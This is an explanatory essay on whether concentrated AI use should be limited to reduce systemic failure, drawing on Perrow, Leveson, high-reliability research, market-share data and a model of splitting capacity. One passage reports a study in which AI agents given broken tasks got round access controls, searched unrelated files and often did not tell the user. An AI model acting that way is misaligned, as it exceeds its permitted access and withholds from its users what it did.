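# Should concentrated AI capability be limited because of systemic fragility and the scale of failure?

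## What concentrated AI capability is and how it can fail

Concentrated AI capability means that much ability, use or authority depends on a single AI model, provider or piece of infrastructure. It has grown because large models cost a great deal to build and little to copy, so a few companies build them and everyone else rents them. Some people argue that societies should limit this concentration and keep AI systems below a certain size, reach or power, because large, tightly connected systems fail on a large scale. Whether they are right depends on how best to keep a single failure from becoming a disaster.

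Suppose that a hospital group, a bank and a power company all run on the same model. The hospitals use it to read laboratory results, the bank to reconcile accounts, and the power company to balance the flows on its lines. The provider releases an update that makes the model faster but also introduces an error, missed in testing, that makes it drop the minus sign from some numbers in tables. Within the hour, a patient whose blood is too acidic appears to have blood that is too alkaline, overdrawn accounts appear to be in credit, and a power line that is exporting electricity appears to be importing it. Nobody intended these errors, and the model has no aims of its own.

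The unit of failure is the largest part of an AI supply that one fault can bring down or corrupt at once. Here it includes the AI service used by the hospitals, the bank, the power company and every other customer who received the update that morning.

### Four kinds of concentration

Ability, share of use, authority and shared foundations can each pile up in one place, and each sets the unit of failure differently.

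Capability becomes concentrated when one model does many jobs well. A hospital group that once used separate programs to read scans, check prescriptions and plan shifts may hand all of this to one general model. A single failure can then affect all of the model's work, even if the hospital group is its only customer.

Share of use depends on how many customers a model has. A modest model that ten thousand firms run can do more widespread damage than a more capable one that only one laboratory uses, because a flaw in one version can affect everyone running it. When many users rely on the same model, or on models similar enough to make the same errors, this is usually called a monoculture.

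European law already has one measure of capability and another of reach, as Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026) explain in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). The Digital Services Act places special duties on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union. Hacker and colleagues distrust the operation count as a guide to systemic risk because it can miss a small model embedded deep in critical infrastructure and include a huge one with little connection to the rest of society.

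Authority to act consists of the permissions and connections that determine which accounts a system can log into, which records it can alter, and which switches it can throw. The unit of failure is everything those permissions reach. A model of middling ability with one customer has a very large unit of failure if that customer is a power company and the model can open circuit breakers across a region. Okta, which sells software for controlling who may log into what, says businesses began shifting in May 2025 from chat assistants to agents that work through multi-step tasks with minimal oversight. Okta has a commercial interest in saying so, but the direction of the shift is plausible.

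AI models from rival companies can depend on the same chips, cloud companies and training data, so a single failure can affect several of them at once. A bank that buys a second model as a backup gains little protection from a data-centre fire if both models run in the same building, or from a blind spot if both learned from the same text. The University of St. Gallen's *AI Resilience* (2026), a report with the insurer Zurich, warns that seemingly independent AI systems can share weaknesses in this way, so failures could spread across entire industries.

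*Load-Bearing*, a Carnegie Endowment study of AI in American infrastructure (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026), points out that AI is becoming essential to managing the electricity grid, while data centres cannot run without power, water and telecommunications. *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (American Security Project, 2026) also raises concerns about this mutual dependence, and adds that market concentration creates single points of failure for the whole country.

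### The vocabulary of accidents

This debate borrows several terms from the study of accidents. A hazard is the harmful event or condition that a safety measure exists to prevent. For a smoke alarm, the hazard is fire. Failure scale is how much harm one failure does, regardless of how likely it is. Airliners crash far less often than cars, but one airliner crash can kill three hundred people. Fragility is a tendency to suffer harm that grows faster than the size of the shock. A wine glass can survive a hundred small knocks but break at one large one, even if the small knocks add up to more force.

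Tight coupling means that parts depend on each other so closely that a fault spreads before anyone can step in, as when cars are driving a few metres apart on a motorway and the front one brakes. Complex interactions are links between parts that the designers did not foresee and the operators cannot easily see. For example, a bathroom pipe leaks onto the fuse box below, the fuse box cuts the power to the garage, and the owner finds thawed food and calls someone to repair the freezer. The sociologist Charles Perrow used the term "normal accident" for an accident that arises from complex interactions and tight coupling even though everyone tries to be safe.

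A systemic failure spreads through many institutions that depend on the same thing, or strikes them all at once. The idea comes from banking. Hacker and colleagues quote Kaufman and Scott's much-cited definition of systemic risk as the risk of breakdown in an entire system rather than in its individual parts. After the 2008 crisis, Schwarcz refined this to describe losses that spread along a chain of institutions. The faulty update reached all three institutions directly from one source, but it could still start a chain. If the power company misreads its flows and blacks out a district, the hospital and the bank lose electricity, and perhaps so does the data centre from which the provider would send the correction.

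Hacker and colleagues also list potential irreversibility as a feature of systemic risk. The most extreme case is irrecoverable loss, which is so large that no later repair or learning can make up for it.

### Three kinds of failure

AI systems can stop, they can give wrong output everywhere at once, and they can take harmful actions by mistake.

Users soon notice when a model stops working. The harm depends on how long the outage lasts and whether people can still do the work without it. Pendleton and colleagues expect people to become less able to do so, because AI will gradually displace human labour and leave them fewer opportunities to intervene or reverse course.

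Wrong output keeps doing harm until someone notices it, because work carries on as usual. Hacker and colleagues give the example of a leading language model with a systematic bias that causes errors in hiring, lending and content moderation. Ordinary errors partly cancel out across a society. For example, an applicant whom one lender wrongly refuses can try another. But if every lender consults the same model, the second lender will make the same mistake.

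An AI model can take harmful actions only if it has the authority to act. If it makes a payment, deletes something or switches something by mistake, the error takes effect before a person has read anything. Pendleton and colleagues compare a bank, where a failed model might cause an unneeded fraud alert, with an electric or water utility, where a failed control system might cut off power and water. The comparison somewhat understates the risk to banks, since a model that moves money can do worse than raise an alert, but it shows how much the scale of a failure depends on what the model controls.

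Fixing one of these failures can cause another. The quickest fix for a model that drops minus signs is to switch it off, but that stops the service for every customer. A hospital group that can no longer run its laboratories without the model might reasonably prefer to keep using the faulty model and check its figures by hand.

### How concentrated AI use is in late 2026

ChatGPT and Gemini are the leading AI products among the general public. OpenAI said at a press briefing that ChatGPT had passed 1.2 billion weekly users, more than 100 million of them paying, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, a Chinese news item of 3 December that relays a Bloomberg report. The company had reported 900 million in February. Much of the growth is recent. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's* (2026) reports a gain of 200 million active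 users in two months. Google's chief executive said Gemini had reached 1 billion users by late October, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). Xinhua gives no period for that count, so it may not be comparable with OpenAI's weekly one.

ChatGPT's lead has shrunk. Its share of the chatbot app market fell from 69.1% in January 2025 to 45.3% a year later, while Gemini's rose from 14.7% to 25.2%, according to data from the firm Apptopia reported by Fortune (2026). *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time* (Hale, 2026) dated the fall below one half to June, so other trackers must count differently.

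Businesses spread their AI use more widely. A March 2026 Enterprise Technology Research survey of about 500 respondents, reported by the software-industry site SaaStr, found OpenAI's models in continuing use at 56% of firms, Anthropic's Claude at 48% and Gemini at 40%. These shares total 144%, so at least 22% of the firms must use two or all three. This is somewhat reassuring, but a firm that uses one model to write code and another to answer customers depends on both and has no backup for either.

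The venture-capital firm a16z surveyed technology chiefs at large companies and found a stronger lead for OpenAI. Its models were in production at 78% of the companies and took about 56% of their spending on models. The survey covered only 100 executives, and a16z is an investor in OpenAI, as The Decoder notes. According to The Decoder, the survey's key finding is that the market is becoming an oligopoly.

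Three companies provide most of the underlying computing. *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026) reports Synergy Research Group's estimates that Amazon took 26% of world spending on cloud infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, Microsoft 19% and Google 16%, for a combined 61% of a $168 billion market. A year earlier, the same three had 63% of a $107 billion market, according to Synergy's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025). These figures cover all cloud computing, not just AI. The model and cloud layers are also starting to merge. Google is both a leading model maker and the third-largest cloud provider, and Anthropic has entered the cloud ranking with 2%.

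The leaders' shares have fallen, substantially in chatbots and very slightly in clouds, but the services that could fail have grown. The three clouds' combined quarterly revenue rose from about $67 billion to about $102 billion, and ChatGPT added some 300 million weekly users between February and December. Absolute numbers matter more than shares for the scale of a failure, because a ChatGPT outage cuts off the same 1.2 billion people whatever its rivals are doing. Shares matter for recovery because they bear on how much capacity rivals have to take those people in. Authority is harder to measure than size or share, because it is much easier to survey firms about which models they use than about what those models can switch off.

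### The argument for limits

In its bare form the argument runs as follows.

1. Nobody can rule out serious failures of AI systems.
2. The harm from a failure grows with concentration, and it grows faster than the benefit.
3. Nobody can show that reliability grows fast enough to compensate.
4. Other safeguards do not close the gap.
5. Therefore societies should limit concentration.

Few people would deny premise 1, whether about AI or other engineered systems. The argument depends far more on premise 2, especially the words "faster than the benefit". If harm and benefit grew in proportion, a model with a billion users would have the same ratio of harm to benefit as a model with a million. The research institute RAND similarly says that the value of AI will depend on how much of its benefit remains after subtracting the harm from accidents, misuse, contagion and wider disruption. That doesn't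 show that the remaining benefit shrinks as systems grow, so premise 2 needs separate evidence.

An obvious objection to premise 3 is that a failure that does ten times the harm but happens a tenth as often does the same harm on average, and a large provider can afford more testing than a small one. Someone who holds premise 3 can accept that large systems are often more reliable. Their claim is that nobody can demonstrate in advance that a large system is as reliable as the larger harm would require.

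The safeguards in premise 4 are redundancy (having a second system that can do the work if the first fails), monitoring (watching for faults in time to stop them) and distributed deployment (spreading the work over many separate, smaller or differently built systems). A limit is a rule that keeps a system's capability, share of use, authority or pace of growth below a set level. All of these are ways to stop one failure from becoming a disaster, and a person could accept premises 1 to 3 and still prefer a backup system to a legal limit.

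Even if we grant all four premises, the conclusion also depends on judging that a limit would do less harm than it prevents. For example, limiting what a hospital's model can do also limits what the hospital can diagnose with it.

None of the four premises assumes malice by people or machines. Premise 1 requires only mistakes, which can be as small as a dropped minus sign. Premise 2 concerns how many institutions are exposed to a single fault, and that number is the same whatever caused the fault. Premises 3 and 4 raise questions that engineers also ask about pumps and aircraft. Malice can make matters worse. The American Security Project lists attacks on data centres alongside grid instability as causes of cascading disruption, and an attacker would have reason to target the largest unit of failure. But grid instability can cause such disruption without an attacker. The argument is therefore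 separate from the better-known fear that an advanced AI might pursue goals of its own. A reader who finds that fear far-fetched can accept every premise here, and evidence that a model has no bad aims would not weaken any of them.

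## The argument that accidents are unavoidable in complex, tightly coupled systems

Premise 1 of the argument for limits is that nobody can rule out serious failures of AI systems. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), Charles Perrow argued that some technological systems will eventually have serious accidents however hard people try to prevent them. If he was right and AI systems are of that kind, premise 1 follows.

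### Three Mile Island and Perrow's chart

In 1979 more than half the core of a nuclear reactor melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Perrow describes four failures behind the accident in *Accidents, Normal* (2001), an encyclopedia article on his theory. Three had happened before, the fourth was in a newly installed safety device, and the operators could easily have handled any one of them alone. Together they produced instrument readings that were correct but misleading. The designers had never considered that pockets of steam could make the readings misleading. The operators cut back the emergency flow of cooling water, as they had been trained to, and made matters worse. The whole core might have melted if someone who arrived about two hours into the accident had not worked out what was happening.

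Perrow drew a general theory from this. Nothing that people design, build and run is perfect, so small failures happen all the time, and designers add alarms and backups to contain them. Now and then two or more small failures interact, get past those safeguards and spread. Perrow called such an accident normal because the possibility is part of the system, even if it happens very rarely. Most accidents are simpler. One part breaks and causes foreseeable damage that more care would have prevented.

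He sorted technologies on a chart with two axes. The first axis runs from linear to complex interactions. An assembly line is linear because a failure in the middle does not interact unexpectedly with a failure near the end. A chemical plant is complex because it uses waste heat from one process to warm another, so parts affect each other in roundabout ways and operators must infer what is happening from indirect readings. The second axis runs from loose to tight coupling. Loosely coupled systems leave room for delays, substitutes and changes of order, while tightly coupled ones have little slack and a single way of doing things.

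| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| **Tight coupling** | Dams, rail transport | Nuclear plants, chemical plants, aircraft |
| **Loose coupling** | Most manufacturing, post offices | Universities, government agencies with many goals |

Perrow expected normal accidents only in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. A dam is tightly coupled but not complex, because people can understand why it fails. Universities are complex and full of surprises, but their coupling is loose enough that they can find a substitute for an absent teacher.

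Perrow judged technologies by how much harm one accident could do, as well as by their complexity and coupling. He sorted them into those to abandon, those to restrict, and those to tolerate and improve, and he placed nuclear power in the first group. The closing passage of his book, which the internet research centre CAIDA reproduces, includes the instruction to "regulate this, regardless of the imperfections of regulation". In 2001 he gave three options for systems that could kill hundreds of people at once: abandon them, limit them by scaling them back sharply, or redesign them with more linear interactions and looser coupling.

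### Disasters that Perrow did not count

Two years after the book appeared, a reactor at Chernobyl exploded. *Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?* (Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy, 2023) describes the disaster as unfolding very much as Perrow had outlined. But Perrow wrote in his 2001 article that Chernobyl, the Bhopal gas leak, the loss of the space shuttle Challenger and the Exxon Valdez oil spill were not normal accidents, because designers, managers and workers had made large and avoidable mistakes.

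He took longer to decide that Fukushima was not a normal accident. Perrow (2011), in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, gave it as an example of the unpredictable, cascading disasters that complex, tightly coupled systems produce. A year later, Perrow (2012) wrote in *Getting to Catastrophe* that neither Fukushima nor Chernobyl qualified as one. By then TEPCO, which ran the Fukushima plant, had admitted that it ignored warnings about earthquakes and tsunamis, evaded regulations and trained its workers poorly. Perrow now thought that complexity and coupling had made the disaster worse but had not caused it.

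After these concessions, the theory explains few of the famous disasters. They weaken premise 1 much less, because a failure is just as serious when a negligent manager causes it as when an unforeseeable interaction does. Perrow also gave reasons why preventable accidents keep happening, and they apply readily to AI companies. Competition pushes firms to run systems harder, investigators often have an interest in blaming the operator, and firms can leave the public to bear much of the losses.

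In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026) explain disasters mainly by how organizations behave. They studied Three Mile Island, Challenger and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, and they argue that AI developers face the same pressures to drift toward failure. In their view, a company can complete every safety process and still cause a catastrophe. This is plausible, but three disasters cannot show how often such drift leads to disaster. Perrow made the same complaint about accident investigations, saying that nobody examines the plants where the same conditions were present and nothing happened.

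Dangerous accidents rarely become catastrophes. After Bhopal, the US government counted 17 chemical releases in the United States over 20 years that could have been as deadly. None was, because the wind, the time of day or the distance to the nearest houses was different. Perrow was also reassured by the year 2000, when many computers failed over the change of date but the failures stayed separate. He concluded that the world was less tightly coupled than many people had thought. He wrote that his theory suits single hard-wired systems, such as one nuclear plant or one aircraft, which may be only loosely connected to each other.

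### Applying the theory to AI

Maas (2018), in *Regulating for ‘normal AI accidents’*, was among the first to argue that AI systems are both complex and tightly coupled. Past estimates put software errors at 15 to 50 per thousand lines of code, and nobody can fully trace how a neural network reaches its output. Operators may therefore overlook near misses that would have warned them of danger. AI systems also act so fast that people may be unable to stop an error in time. Maas thought it plausible that many AI applications are more prone to normal accidents than nuclear power or aviation.

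Maas made an exception for AI whose advice passes through slow human institutions. A biased program that advises judges on sentencing does harm, but courts take long enough over each case that someone could spot the bias. Maas worried most about competition, especially between armed forces, where rival systems may react to each other in ways that neither side foresaw. Maas recommended making AI less opaque or less tightly coupled, restricting its autonomy or speed outside the setting it was built for, and varying the designs in use.

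*Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) describes an older example of an unforeseen interaction. In the 1970s and 1980s, engineers began to replace fixed controllers, such as thermostats, with adaptive ones that adjust their own settings. During a long calm period, an adaptive controller receives too little varied information to keep its settings right, so they drift until the controller starts to oscillate violently. The oscillation supplies the missing information, and the controller corrects itself and settles. The designers could not have predicted this behavior, because it happened only when the controller was running a real plant.

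Williams and Yampolskiy reviewed the 92 incidents then in a public database of AI failures and found some degree of malicious intent in only eight. The database contains only incidents that people chose to report, but the count supports the assumption that AI can fail badly without malice.

Bianchi and colleagues were more cautious. They judged the AI of their time to be complex but not yet tightly coupled, because "few systems pipe models together", and they expected future AI to join nuclear plants in the dangerous category of systems that are both. Their example of complexity is machine translation. Older programs translated in several steps, and engineers could check the result of each. A neural network translates in one step, with no intermediate results to check. This differs somewhat from Perrow's concern, which was unforeseen links between parts, because a neural network is a single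 part that nobody understands well. Connecting such a part to others makes unforeseen links more likely, but a model that drafts letters on its own does not resemble a nuclear plant.

They also rejected Perrow's most drastic remedy, saying that abandoning AI was "not an option" because it had become too entangled with future economic development. They preferred to loosen the coupling. If a carmaker connects a language model to the brakes and steering, for example, a screen could ask the driver to confirm each operation. This helps only if the driver thinks before confirming. Maas points out that in the 2003 Gulf War, the crews of Patriot air-defence missiles were nominally in control but trusted the system's mistaken judgements and shot down friendly aircraft.

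### What agents have changed

The judgement that AI is loosely coupled is already out of date, because companies now use agents that call other programs and, increasingly, other agents. One agent's output becomes the next agent's input, often before anyone has read it. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes how an agent can accept another's mistake as valid and pass it on. The danger is greater when all the agents run on the same model, because they miss the same kinds of error, and when none of them checks the result against the purpose of the whole task. In the hospital with the faulty update, one agent could read a blood result without its minus sign and pass it to a second agent that drafts the treatment, and a third could then order the drugs.

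There is good evidence that agents interact in complex ways. *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (Shah, Morovati and colleagues, 2026) analysed 385 faults from 40 open-source agent projects. The most common causes were mismatched data formats (28.0%) and changes in outside software the agent relied on (21.9%), so about half of the faults arose where one component met another. Many were hard to diagnose because the software handled errors badly and kept poor records. The sample consists of faults that developers had found and fixed, so it probably understates how obscure such faults can be. *EAIR* (2026), a study of agents in company systems, also looks for risks at the boundaries between agents, and credits organization theory, including Perrow's, with anticipating several of them.

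In *Agent Meltdowns*, Jha, Triedman and colleagues (2026) gave agents simple tasks and introduced a small fault: a missing file, an unavailable web page or a refused permission. They did not attack the agents or ask them to misbehave. In 1,297 of 2,000 runs (64.9%), the agent responded with unsafe behaviour, such as searching through unrelated files or getting round access controls. In half of those runs, it did not tell the user.

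One of the team's trial runs resembles a small normal accident. An agent could not find a file on a researcher's website, so it searched the researcher's other public files and read them all. One was a well-known AI safety test that contained dangerous requests. The AI provider flagged and blocked the team's account, and the incident eventually reached the university's administration and campus security. The missing file, the helpful agent, the published safety test and the account check were each harmless or useful on their own, but together they produced the incident.

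The team broke the tasks on purpose, so the 64.9% does not measure how often agents misbehave in ordinary work. Most runs also used models from OpenAI's GPT-5 series, which newer models have since overtaken. But giving the model more time to think did not make the unsafe behaviour less frequent, so there is little reason to assume that better reasoning alone will remove it.

How tightly agents are coupled depends on how many connections they have and how easily errors pass along them. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) treats the accidental spread of a fault like the spread of a disease. If each agent passes its work to *c* others on average, and a fault crosses each connection with probability *q*, one faulty agent infects about *c* × *q* others. With ten connections and a 5% chance of transmission, it infects 0.5 others on average, and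 the fault soon dies out. With a 20% chance, it infects two, and the number of newly affected agents initially doubles at each step. A modest change in how carefully agents check their inputs can therefore determine whether an error stays local or spreads widely. *Beyond Single-Agent Safety* (2025) calls the point at which individually reliable agents become an unstable group the "Emergent Systemic Risk Horizon" and proposes ways to look for it.

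Boris Tane, who has founded a company on the idea, argues that AI agents should respond first when software breaks down and call a person only when they cannot fix it, though he doubts that most teams will do this. In *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, Hochstein (2026) compares relying on agents this way to automating a control system with some of the most complex software ever built. An agent that misdiagnoses a fault could add a second one while trying to repair the first.

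Agents have therefore moved some uses of AI toward the dangerous corner of Perrow's chart. Nobody knows how many, because nobody can infer how tightly coupled a system is from the fact that it contains AI. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) likewise argues that anyone applying Perrow's theory to a particular AI deployment must first work out what interacts with what.

### Leveson's objections

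The engineers Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009) give the most thorough criticism of Perrow in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*. They accept that complexity and tight coupling make accidents more likely, but deny that he could use these properties to rank whole industries by risk.

Leveson and colleagues first object that the chart leaves out the hazard. It deals with how likely an accident is, and they ask, "likelihood of what?" Perrow had noticed that bakeries transform materials, as chemical plants do, without being dangerous, and he attributed this to their linear interactions. Leveson and colleagues reply that a bakery, however complex, could not explode like a refinery, because it contains neither the energy nor the poisons. Likewise, a complex system of fast-moving agents that writes advertisements can do little harm, while a simple program that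 opens circuit breakers can do a lot. This is a serious defect in the chart, but less so in Perrow's advice, which did take account of how much harm an accident could do.

They also compare the chart with the accident record. Perrow put nuclear weapons and aircraft in the dangerous corner, yet no nuclear weapon had detonated by accident in more than 60 years, and airliners crash very rarely. Mining and manufacturing, which he rated as safer, have many accidents. The manufacturing example is weak evidence against Perrow, because the high-accident manufacturers they name are refineries and chemical plants, and he listed chemical plants alongside nuclear plants.

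Aviation is harder for Perrow to explain. In *Accidents, Normal* he granted that commercial flying was safer than being at home, but he held that growing air traffic would still guarantee catastrophic crashes, most of them preventable and some inherent in the system. That argument defends a prediction about the number of crashes, but it does not explain why a complex, tightly coupled technology has such a low crash rate.

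One explanation is that Perrow misclassified systems. He gave each industry a single position, although designs within an industry differ. Leveson and colleagues point out that spacecraft designers favour cautious, loosely coupled designs, and that American nuclear plants resemble each other because the country historically mandated one basic design. Perrow admitted in his book that he might have judged coupling partly from accident rates, reasoning that a good record "must" mean loose coupling. If he did, the theory could hardly be proved wrong. He called for tests with stricter measures, and in 2001 he welcomed a study by Wolf and Berniker that had measured complexity and coupling. Its results supported his theory, but it covered only the petroleum industry.

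Air traffic controllers divide the sky into sectors, hand aircraft over at fixed points, and keep them far enough apart that there is time to correct a mistake. Leveson and colleagues conclude that air traffic control is safe because its designers made it loosely coupled. Perrow similarly wrote in 2001 that separation rules and narrow routes had loosened the system. Both sides of the dispute therefore accept that engineers can change a dangerous system so that it is no longer both complex and tightly coupled but still does its job.

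Perrow defined accidents as starting from failures, but Leveson and colleagues show that they can happen when every part works. As the Mars Polar Lander descended, its legs unfolded and sent stray signals, as engineers knew they would. As specified, the software treated these signals as a landing and shut down the engines. The craft crashed, although the legs, the software and the engines had all worked as designed. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) applies this lesson to AI. A company that tests each of its models separately and finds nothing wrong still does not know whether they are safe together.

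### Organizations that rarely fail

Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and other researchers answered Perrow by studying organizations that do dangerous work but seldom have disasters, among them two aircraft carriers and US air traffic control. They called these high-reliability organizations. Karl Weick and colleagues later described five habits they share: they worry constantly about failure, distrust simple explanations, watch daily operations closely, prepare to recover from mishaps, and defer to whoever knows most about the problem. *High reliability organizations*, an essay on this research, quotes the political scientist Scott Sagan's summary that a well-designed organization can make up for its members' known weaknesses. In *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations*, Dietterich (2018) applies this research to AI, arguing that in high-risk uses, the people and the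 AI together must work as a high-reliability organization.

Leveson and colleagues doubt that these habits would work as well elsewhere. The organizations in the studies understood their technology almost completely, changed it slowly, and had safety as a main purpose. An aircraft carrier in peacetime, for example, can cancel its flights in bad weather and lose little. The researchers had also chosen organizations for their good records, so the studies cannot show that the habits produced those records. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) adds that these operations were fairly simple and loosely coupled, so their safety, if it is evidence for either side, supports Perrow.

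AI companies would struggle to meet any of these conditions. Nobody comes close to fully understanding a large model, new versions replace old ones quickly, and the companies exist to sell a service. Weick's habits may still help them, but air traffic control's record is weak evidence of how much they would help.

Sagan tested both theories on the American nuclear forces, which had strong reasons to put safety first. He found many accidents and near misses. Training was often ineffective, people failed to learn from mistakes, and the interests of particular groups took priority over safety. According to Perrow, Sagan judged that normal accident theory explained these cases better. But no weapon had detonated, and Leveson and colleagues observe that a reader can take the near misses as proof of either good luck or robust defences.

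Shrivastava and colleagues, whose work Williams and Yampolskiy summarise, think both sides neglected time. An organisation may begin with strict procedures and well-trained staff. As years pass without an accident, people find quicker ways of working and depart from the written rules. This does no harm until an emergency requires close coordination that they are no longer prepared for. A hospital might check every figure from its AI model in the first month, one in ten by the end of the year, and none after that. When a faulty update arrives, staff no longer do the check that would have caught it, even though the rules still require it.

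Whether an accident is "unavoidable" also depends on the period considered. Suppose a plant has a one in 10,000 chance of a serious accident each year. It would eventually have one if it ran forever, but over a working life of 40 years the chance is only about 0.4%. For 400 such plants, failing independently, the chance of at least one accident in those 40 years is about 80%. "Unavoidable" is therefore meaningless without a stated period and number of systems, and Shrivastava and colleagues make this point when they call inevitability "immaterial for practical purposes".

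### Removing the hazard

Perrow thought some technologies could not be fixed because he believed safety measures add complexity and so create new ways to fail. Leveson and colleagues agree that redundancy can do this, but they consider it one of the least effective and most expensive ways to make a system safe. They would rather remove the hazard or make it much less likely. Engineers can replace a poisonous material with a harmless one, cut needless complexity, loosen the coupling, or fit interlocks, which block dangerous combinations of actions. Dulac and colleagues add that some precautions, such as lifeboats on a ship, work even if nobody predicted what would go wrong.

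These remedies are close to what advocates of limits want. Taking away a model's permission to open circuit breakers removes a hazard. Capping the share of a region's hospitals that rely on one model reduces the number that a single fault can reach. Neither measure requires predicting that an update will drop minus signs. A cap on capability fits the argument less well, because a weaker model that can still open the breakers leaves the hazard in place and may make more mistakes.

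Leveson and colleagues would still object to a limit that ignored how a system was built. They analyze each system and its hazards, whereas a legal threshold, such as the AI Act's count of training operations, applies equally to very different systems. They also warn that simple, loosely coupled designs are often less efficient and may not do the job well enough. Perrow likewise reported that Canada's nuclear reactors were said to be safer and more forgiving than American ones but far less efficient. American power companies had enlarged a small reactor designed for the navy to save money, in his view to an unsafe size.

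Perrow's argument still supports the claim that accidents are likely under certain designs, but not that they are inevitable in a whole industry. Research on medical agents supports this narrower claim. *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (2026) reports that errors spread most easily when all the agents draw on a shared pool of information, and that decentralized arrangements absorb errors before they spread. It concludes that resilience depends on how the agents are connected, not on how accurate each one is. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* gives more weight to accuracy, because every cascade of errors begins with one agent's mistake. The two views are compatible because accuracy affects how often a cascade starts, while the connections between agents affect how far it spreads.

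Premise 1 holds in any case, because negligence, drift or an unforeseen interaction could each cause a serious failure. But it doesn't help much in deciding which AI systems to limit. Within one industry, the same model might draft letters for a clerk to check and run a group of agents that moves money overnight. Perrow's reasoning gives a bank good reason to worry about the agents but hardly any to worry about the letters.

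## How the harm from one failure grows with size

Premise 2 of the argument for limits is that the harm from a failure grows with concentration, and faster than the benefit does. Perrow defended a version of this claim in *The Next Catastrophe* (2007). His earlier work was about why accidents happen, but in this book he argued that they do so much damage because societies put too much in one place.

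### Shrinking the targets

Governments usually try to prevent disasters, limit the damage with building codes and evacuation plans, and send help afterwards. Perrow wanted all of this to continue, but he expected every kind of protection to fail sometimes, partly because people use organisations for purposes other than the official ones. He considered FEMA, the US disaster agency, a model of its kind in the mid-1990s. By the time Hurricane Katrina struck in 2005, the government had moved it into a new department, cut its budget for natural disasters and staffed it with inexperienced political appointees. Perrow thought New Orleans, which then had about 450,000 people, could have been a third of that size and much easier to defend and evacuate.

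He blamed concentrations of energy (such as explosive and poisonous materials), of people in risky places, and of economic and political power. He counted the "monoculture" that Microsoft had created with Windows as a concentration of power. These concentrations reinforce each other, because powerful firms can resist rules that would make them store less poison and store it near fewer people.

American railways carry chlorine in tank cars that hold 90 tons. Perrow wrote that a release from one car, whether by tornado, accident or bomb, could endanger up to seven million people. *Preventing Catastrophic Chemical Attacks*, from CISAC, a security research centre at Stanford, estimates that an attack on one car in a city could kill 100,000 people within hours. Stockton (2007), in a *Book Review* of Perrow's work, highlights two of his remedies, sending the trains around large cities and putting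 less chlorine in each shipment.

In August 2016 a rail car carrying nearly 90 tons of chlorine ruptured in New Martinsville, West Virginia. FEMA records that the whole load escaped over two and a half hours and drifted down the Ohio River valley. Because New Martinsville is a small town, the gas threatened far fewer people than it would have in Chicago, which is the case for rerouting such shipments away from large cities.

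The benefit of smaller shipments is harder to judge. If a railway replaces one car carrying 90 tons of gas with nine cars carrying 10 tons each, it has nine cars that might rupture. The change makes people safer on average only if releasing a ninth of the gas does less than a ninth of the harm, or if small cars rupture less often.

Perrow did not think smaller targets would help against every kind of disaster. An epidemic can devastate a small town as well as a large city, and some harms from AI may likewise depend little on the size of the system that causes them.

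### A model of splitting

The question about the tank cars has a general form. Suppose a society needs a total capacity *S* of some service and splits it into *n* equal units, each of size *s* = *S*/*n*. Each unit fails with probability *p* in any year and does harm *c*·*s*ᵃ when it fails. The constant *c* sets the scale, and the exponent *a* measures how fast harm grows with size. With *n* units, the expected harm per year is

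*n* · *p* · *c* · (*S*/*n*)ᵃ = *p* · *c* · *S*ᵃ · *n*¹⁻ᵃ

Only the last factor changes when the society splits the same capacity into more units. If *a* is above 1, that factor shrinks as *n* grows, so splitting helps.

If *a* equals 1, splitting leaves the average harm unchanged. This is roughly true of airliners. Two aircraft with 275 seats each will kill as many passengers on average as one of the new 550-seat aircraft Perrow worried about, if each is as reliable as the larger one, because together they crash twice as often but kill half as many people each time.

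If *a* is below 1, splitting increases the total harm. A burst water main closes a road whether the hole is one metre long or ten, so ten small bursts on ten roads cause more disruption than one large burst.

Total capacity stays the same in the model, and so does the benefit, so harm grows "faster than the benefit" when *a* is above 1. Larger units may also be cheaper or more useful for their size, in which case harm has to accelerate enough to outweigh that advantage.

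With *S* = 100, *a* = 2, *c* = 1 and *p* = 0.01, a single unit does harm of 100² = 10,000 when it fails. It fails once a century on average, so its expected harm is 100 per year. If it is split into ten independent units of size 10, each does harm of 10² = 100 when it fails. Their combined expected harm is 10 × 0.01 × 100 = 10 per year, nine-tenths less than the single unit's.

Real units often fail together, because they share a supplier, a data centre or a flaw. Engineers describe this with a common-cause share, β, the fraction of a unit's failures that come from a cause striking all the units at once. The expected harm becomes

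*p* · *c* · *S*ᵃ · [β + (1 − β) · *n*¹⁻ᵃ]

With β = 0.3, the shared cause has a probability of 0.003 per year and makes every unit fail at once. The resulting harm of 10,000 adds 30 to the yearly average. Separate failures add 10 × 0.007 × 100 = 7. The total of 37 is still well below 100, but splitting further would achieve little, because the shared cause would keep the average at 30 or above even with a thousand units. The figure of 0.3 is illustrative, and the actual correlation between AI models would have to be measured.

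Small units may also be less reliable. If each of the ten fails five times as often as the single large unit, their average rises from 37 to 185, which exceeds the large unit's 100. The break-even ratio is 100/37, or about 2.7. A larger *a* would raise it only slightly, because it cannot exceed 1/β, about 3.3 here, however steeply harm accelerates.

The figure of 185 assumes that the shared cause also strikes five times as often. Small providers might instead make more mistakes of their own because they test less, while the shared cause is a data centre fire that is no more likely than before. Separate failures would then add 35 to the average and the fire would add 30, for a total of 65, so splitting would still be better. Critics who argue that small providers fail more often therefore also need to explain why.

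### Losses that nobody can make good

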